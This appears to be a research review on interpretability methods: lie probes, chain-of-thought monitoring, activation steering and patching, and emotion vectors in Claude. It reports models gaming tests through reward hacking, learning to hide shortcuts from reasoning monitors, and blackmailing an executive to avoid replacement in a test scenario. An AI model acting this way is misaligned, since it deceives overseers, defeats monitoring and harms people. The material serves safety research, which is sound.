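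Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and no true answer did, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction.

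To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers to each question after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which the true answer did not follow a request. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]".

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the character instruction | True answer disobeys |
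|---|---|---|---|
| Statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

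A score of 0.032 is as far from chance (0.5) as 0.968, so the probe with that score reliably tracked something, but it was closer to obedience than to truth. Obedience and truth usually go together in the probe's training data because developers train models to be honest, so a false answer tends to break a rule. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on the obedience test, and it had ranked answers the wrong way round in the first test.

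The new probe did better because its training examples included cases where the model was told to answer falsely, so obedience no longer coincided with truth. That training almost guaranteed its perfect score on the obedience test. The result with the characters is more impressive, since the probe had not trained on them. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect further confusions that nobody has identified. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

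Other studies find that lie probes transfer poorly. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be almost perfect on data like its training data and worse than chance on other data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure. They still recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each.

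A deeper problem is getting correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack cases they can confidently call honest or deceptive, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. If researchers tell a model to lie, they know its false answer is deliberate, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. If they wait for a model to say something false unprompted, it may have made a mistake or drifted into playing a character.

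Von Klinski and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question five times without giving the model a character to play. They kept only the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, and counted any contradiction of those answers as a lie. This rule is sensible for safety, since a false answer can harm a user whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't distinguish lying from playing a character who says false things. The label comes from another marker, the model's usual answers, so the probe's accuracy measures agreement between two markers.

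### Written reasoning as a marker

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought, without a probe. The text can also influence the answer, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. The written steps may be part of the process that produces the answer when the problem is hard, but may be a by-product when it is easy.

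Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) did this by putting hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. The absence of a hint from the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the hint played no part, though a mention is good evidence that it did.

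Written reasoning has still proved useful for catching reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a second model could detect reward hacking far better by reading the reasoning than from actions and outputs alone, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored.

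OpenAI found that penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed a shortcut helped as long as the pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, models learned to reason without revealing their intentions. The blogger thezvi concludes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

### Google's training run and Goodhart's law

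Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case that arose by accident. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. In a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, Google gives these results:

- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%.
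- Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

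To see what happened to the marker, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions took a shortcut at first, that this number then grew by 26% to 126, and that the reasoning mentions a shortcut only if the model took it.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Chance of a shortcut if the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

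The marker's sensitivity fell from 89% to 64%, so reasoning that looked clean became four times as likely to contain a hidden shortcut. On these assumptions, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by about 10%, much less than the use of related vocabulary did. The model may have kept mentioning many shortcuts in fewer or vaguer words.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

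An example with invented rewards shows why. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes, so they earn 0.6 and 1 on average. Mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't discourage it. Now suppose a shortcut loses half a point if it is visible in the reasoning. A visible shortcut then earns 0.5, which is less than an honest attempt, but a hidden one still earns 1. The penalty was meant to favour honest attempts over shortcuts, but the model earns the most by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

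Before the penalty, the model's reasoning mentioned most shortcuts because they were part of what it was working out. After the penalty, the text also depended on the grade the model expected, which had nothing to do with whether it took a shortcut. Training can therefore make the reasoning a less reliable marker in every later use of that model, whereas the drugs that suppressed premature heartbeats did not make the heartbeats a less reliable sign in other patients.

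Penalizing a marker does not always break its link to the process. The penalty works as intended if the easiest way to avoid it is to change the process, which is presumably why light pressure helped in OpenAI's experiments. But it is hard to know when the penalty has stopped working. Google could tell because shortcuts also leave traces in the solutions, which served as a second readout. That check is not available for an intention that a model has not yet acted on.

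Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding the penalty preserves the marker only if nothing else would lead the model to control its reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what its reasoning shows, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

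The same caution applies to probes. A developer could penalise a model whenever a lie probe gives a high score, but the model might then learn to make false statements that the probe misses. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion. The detector's score would improve in both cases, so developers need a separate test, not used in training, to tell which one happened.

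## Changing internal signals in neural networks

Walsh and Barkett could read a signal in a small model but could not change the model's choices by adding to that signal. In many other experiments, changing a model's activations has changed its behaviour, sometimes dramatically. Researchers usually name the pattern they change after a state, such as desperation, but a change in behaviour doesn't show that the model entered that state.

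### Steering and patching

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents it, and adding the vector at certain layers while the model generates text. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love".

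In an invented example with two activations, the averages are (1, 3) for angry texts and (4, 1) for calm texts. Subtracting the calm average from the angry one gives the "anger" vector, (−3, 2). If a new prompt produces (2, 5), adding half the vector gives (0.5, 6). This shifts the activations rather than setting them to fixed values, so they still depend on the prompt.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

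1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If copying a component's values from the first run into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The copied values occurred naturally in the first run, which is an advantage over steering, but the rest of the model may never have received them together with a prompt about the Colosseum.

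Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering methods count as causal interventions because they target specific variables and have predictable effects. But changing the wrong thing can also have a predictable effect on the output. Suppose a model tracks a switch that is off (0), and the next instruction is either "keep" or "flip". Researchers want to change the model's record of the switch to 1.

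| Next instruction | Answer without intervention | Answer if the record is now 1 | Answer if the model is just biased towards "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If researchers test only "keep", they can't tell a changed record from a biased answer. Testing "flip" distinguishes the two, because a model that uses the new record should then answer 0.

### Editing a state that the model goes on to use

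Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, to follow a sequence of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. Each state consists of two visible bits, which depend only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The researchers used two sets of rules, the quaternion and dihedral groups.

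They gave the model a correct written record up to the hidden bit of the current state, and changed its activations for that token at layer 12. To do this, they computed the average activations for each state, then added the difference between the averages for the two values of the hidden bit, restricted to 16 directions. The text stayed the same, so the text and the activations now indicated different current states.

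The model mostly applied the next move to the value edited into its activations, doing so in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. After control edits, in random directions or in directions outside the chosen 16, it did so in about 2% of cases. The researchers scored only cases where the edited and original states led to different next bits, so after control edits the model nearly always continued from the original state.

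Two further tests make it unlikely that the edit merely biased the model's answer. In the first, the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, and the model's next state changed to match. In the second, they copied in activations from a real run in which the same state had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 90% under the dihedral rules, and otherwise gave the next bit from the copied run.

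The effect depended on training. The hidden bit was perfectly readable from the activations in the original model too, because the model had just read it as text. It was also perfectly readable in a version trained to give only final answers. But the edit did not control the next state better than chance in either of these versions. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave agreement of 0.93 and 0.94 after the full training.

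The edit worked less well when the model wrote the whole record itself. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the next state followed the edited value in 90% of cases under the dihedral rules and 66% under the quaternion rules, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set. The final answer followed the edited value in 85% of cases under the dihedral rules and 72% under the quaternion rules.

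Based on this experiment, Shih and colleagues propose that an intervention counts as changing a computational state only if later computation uses the edited value according to that state's own rules. They distinguish this from two weaker results: an edit at the end of the network may simply change the answer, and an edit at an earlier layer may influence later computation without supplying a value that the computation uses as the state.

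The criterion is hard to meet because researchers need to know the rules. Here they had written the rules themselves, but nobody has an equally exact rule for how a belief or an emotion should change when new information arrives.

### Vectors far larger than a natural change

The same researchers tested a common kind of steering vector, called a function vector, on two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples and a new word. The shuffled version of a prompt paired the answers with the wrong words, which hid the task.

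The researchers built the vector by averaging the outputs of a few influential components over 45 correct prompts. They then used it to try to restore the right answer on 64 shuffled prompts. For comparison, they copied in the last token's activations from the matching correct prompt at every remaining layer. In the table, 1 equals the improvement from this repeated copying.

| Change to the model's activations | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
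|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations at every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activations at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, enlarged to the same strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction at the same strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

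The usual steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Successful steering therefore did not work by recreating the activations the model normally has at that layer when it does the task.

Size alone doesn't explain the effect either. In Llama, only the vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked about as well, so someone who tested only the intended vector could have wrongly concluded that its effect was specific to the past tense.

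Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turned the added vector into a state that would last without it. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In another test, they swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. The steering effect did not switch to the new correct label, so the vector was not a general signal for "correct answer".

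The failure at natural size is weaker evidence than it may appear. Even the exact activations from the correct prompt had no effect when copied in at that one layer and token, so a vector of the same length had little chance of working there. The model may represent the task at other tokens or spread it across several layers. The researchers also studied only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The experiment is a good counterexample to the assumption that successful steering restores a natural state, but it doesn't show how often that assumption fails.

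### Steering along a curve

One response is to keep the edited activations within the range the model normally produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lay roughly on a loop, in the order of the week.

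Ordinary steering from one day to another follows a straight line through the inside of the loop, where the model's activations do not normally lie. Manifold steering follows the loop itself, which is a manifold (a smooth curve or surface) fitted through the averages. It moved the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to words that were not days.

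The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention. Averaged over tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, manifold steering stayed about 2.8 times closer. They then searched for activations that would produce natural outputs all along the path. For weekdays, the activations they found lay much nearer to the loop than the straight line did, but the match was weaker for ages.

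This is good evidence that the shape of the loop matters to the model's answers. But the edits were at layer 28 of 32, so they may have changed an answer that was almost complete. To meet the criterion of Shih and colleagues, an edit from Monday to Thursday would have to change the result of a later step, so that adding one day, for example, gives Friday. The method also needs a concept whose values researchers can label and put in order. The curve to follow is much less clear for a belief or an emotion.

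### The dispute over patching within a subspace

Although patching copies values from a real run, it can also create unnatural activations when researchers patch only one direction within a component instead of all its activations. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion and use a toy network to show how it happens.

The network copies its input to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units equal the input, and the second is always zero. The output is

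output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The input therefore affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but never varies. Suppose the input is 1 and researchers patch in values from a run where the input was 5.

| What they patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
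| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The whole of the first and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the sum of the first two units has to rise from 1 to 5. Patching along that direction splits the increase equally, adding 2 to each unit. This activates the second unit, which is normally dormant, and the output becomes 5, as it would if the researchers had found where the network stores its input. But the network doesn't use the second unit when it runs unpatched, and copying the full values of both units has no effect on the output.

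Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model. Each sentence in the task introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just before naming the person John gave something to, so the right next word was "Mary". They searched one of the model's layers for a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

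They don't reject the method, because they also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that further experiments supported. But they argue that illusory directions probably exist in most layers between two communicating parts of a model, and they think it implausible that the model uses all of them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how a network represents information. The toy network, for instance, can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways at once. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the layers in question produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right.

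Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test for illusions can reject a correct answer. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether patching along the rest still works. When they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects that unit.

Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and the figure of 1.8 comes from patching without restoring its length. Makelov and colleagues' code restores it. Wu and colleagues say that this makes the problem worse, but in the toy network patching then gives 5 for the third unit. It also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so both pass the test. The objection that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones therefore holds with or without this correction, at least in a network this small.

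The last row of the table supports the claim that a direction can control the output. The word "illusion" is fair only if researchers go further and conclude that the network normally works through that direction, which is wrong because the second unit is zero for every input. Similarly, a chemical that can turn ordinary rats purple may not be the reason a purple strain is purple.

### Unnatural activations

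In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that common interventions often shift activations outside the range a model normally produces. The shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway the model does not otherwise use. They adapted a training method that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which makes harmful shifts less likely.

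According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers still lack a principled way to distinguish interventions that succeed for the right reason from those that succeed for the wrong reason, partly because nobody knows which are which in a real network. A measure of how unusual the activations are responds to both kinds.

A small edit can still be misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs. In the toy network, the illusory patch is half as long as that difference, yet it gives the second unit a value that no input produces. Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole component is more informative but not decisive, because the direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location.

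### Emotion vectors in Claude

The best-known attempt to find and change emotion-like signals in a large model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. Every story was about a character who felt the emotion, but they told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms.

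They then recorded the model's activations on the stories. The vector for "desperate" is the average activation over the desperate stories minus the average over the stories for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns could affect the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user described taking Tylenol, the "afraid" signal grew stronger as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though nothing else in the message changed. The main differences among the vectors also resembled those psychologists find among human emotions. The largest separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings.

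However, the vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the text the model was processing or about to generate, whether that emotion was the user's, the assistant's or a story character's. They did not track one individual's mood. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a lasting emotional state that a speaker did not express. It did well on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents its responses were weak and occurred on passages with little emotional content.

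### What steering with the vectors did

In one experiment, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail the executive. They changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

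| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering with the vectors also affected reward hacking. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered just as strongly towards it.

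These results show that the vectors influence behaviour. A general disturbance is unlikely to explain them, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, and adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. However, the 5% figure doesn't show that the change was natural in size. Shih and colleagues compared their vectors with the natural difference between two prompts, which can be far smaller than the activations. The equivalent here would be the difference in the "desperate" signal between runs that end in blackmail and runs that don't.

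The blackmail rate is also an imperfect measure. With stronger steering away from "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. This was hardly better behaviour, but the researchers did not count it as blackmail. Strong steering towards "angry" had a similar result. From the blackmail rate alone, someone could conclude that extreme anger made the model safer than moderate anger.

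Steering with the "desperate" vector could also affect behaviour partly through the text the model writes. The vector directly makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and once the model has written that its situation is urgent, it may continue in a way that fits. The written reasoning did become frantic in the blackmail runs. But in the programming tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even where the text showed no sign of emotion, so frantic wording can't be the whole explanation.

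### Emotion concepts or emotional states

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They explicitly do not claim that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, adds that describing a model as "desperate" can be useful because the word refers to a measurable pattern that affects the model's behaviour.

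The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In their view, an emotion has two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how the individual responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to escape, and these changes last for a while. Their definition doesn't require consciousness or a body. They accept that Claude's representations partly perform the first function, but they see no evidence of the second. They conclude that the vectors represent emotion concepts but are not emotional states.

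The researchers derived the vectors from stories about fictional characters, which supports this reading. A model needs some representation of desperation to write about a desperate character, just as a novelist does. The desperation vector was also active when the executive in the emails begged a colleague to keep his secret. Since the vector responds to anyone's desperation, its activity is poor evidence that the model itself is desperate.

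Goldenberg and Gross also argue that having a consistent vector for each emotion makes the model unlike the human brain, where the same emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and situations. This argument is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion no matter how much the stories vary. The vector's existence therefore doesn't show that the model represents every case of fear in the same way.

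Researchers could also test their claim that the model's attention does not narrow. A language model's architecture is fixed, but the weight the model gives to each earlier token depends on its activations, so steering with the "afraid" vector might make it give more weight to threatening parts of a document. Sofroniew and colleagues concentrated on what the model wrote and chose, so their results don't show whether steering has this effect.

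In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that steering provides strong evidence that the model uses the representations in a weak sense, but doesn't show that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as an emotion does. Zare adds that nobody has systematically checked whether the signals stay the same when a situation is reworded.

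Several results would make an emotional state more plausible:

- **Coordinated effects.** Steering towards "afraid" changes what the model attends to and recalls, as well as what it writes.
- **Persistence.** The effects outlast the steering and fade when the threat is resolved. Zare cites an experiment on the hypothalamus in which natural patterns of stimulation produced a lasting emotional state, while activity returned to normal after unnatural ones.
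- **Dependence on the situation.** A desperate person threatens someone only if the threat might help. If steering increased blackmail just as much when blackmail could not prevent the replacement, the vector would look more like a bias towards drastic actions.

The third test applies Shih and colleagues' criterion to emotions, but uses a rough expectation instead of an exact rule. Existing results offer limited support, since the same vector increased threats in one setting and cheating in another, and each behavior fit its setting. None of these tests would show whether the model feels anything.

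### Asking the model about an implanted concept

Doctors can ask someone whether a drug made them anxious. If language models could report on their own activations, their answers might serve as a second readout, separate from the behaviour that steering changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether they can in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might implant a thought, added a concept's vector to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they noticed an implanted thought and, if so, what it was about.

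Claude Opus 4.1 reported an implanted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. A report is therefore good evidence of an implant. But if half of all trials contain an implant, the lack of a report only lowers the chance of an implant from 50% to about 44%.

Saying "yes" is better evidence than naming the concept. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in reply to almost any question, so naming the concept may be a direct effect of the steering. Nothing about bread makes "yes" the natural answer, and Lindsey also checked that the vectors did not simply make the model agree with everything.

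Replications suggest that the ability is real but narrow. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha also got a 20% success rate with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell sharply when they changed the wording or offered a choice of concepts. But the same model could sort implants into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reported in 2026 that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened but often could not identify it, and tended to guess common words such as "apple".

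If a model can detect a disturbance but not identify it, its reports do little to show whether steering produced desperation. Asking the model directly about desperation has the same problem as asking about bread, because the "desperate" vector makes the word "desperate" more likely. Researchers would learn more from an answer that the vector does not directly make more likely, such as a rating on a scale whose numbers they randomly reassign in each trial.
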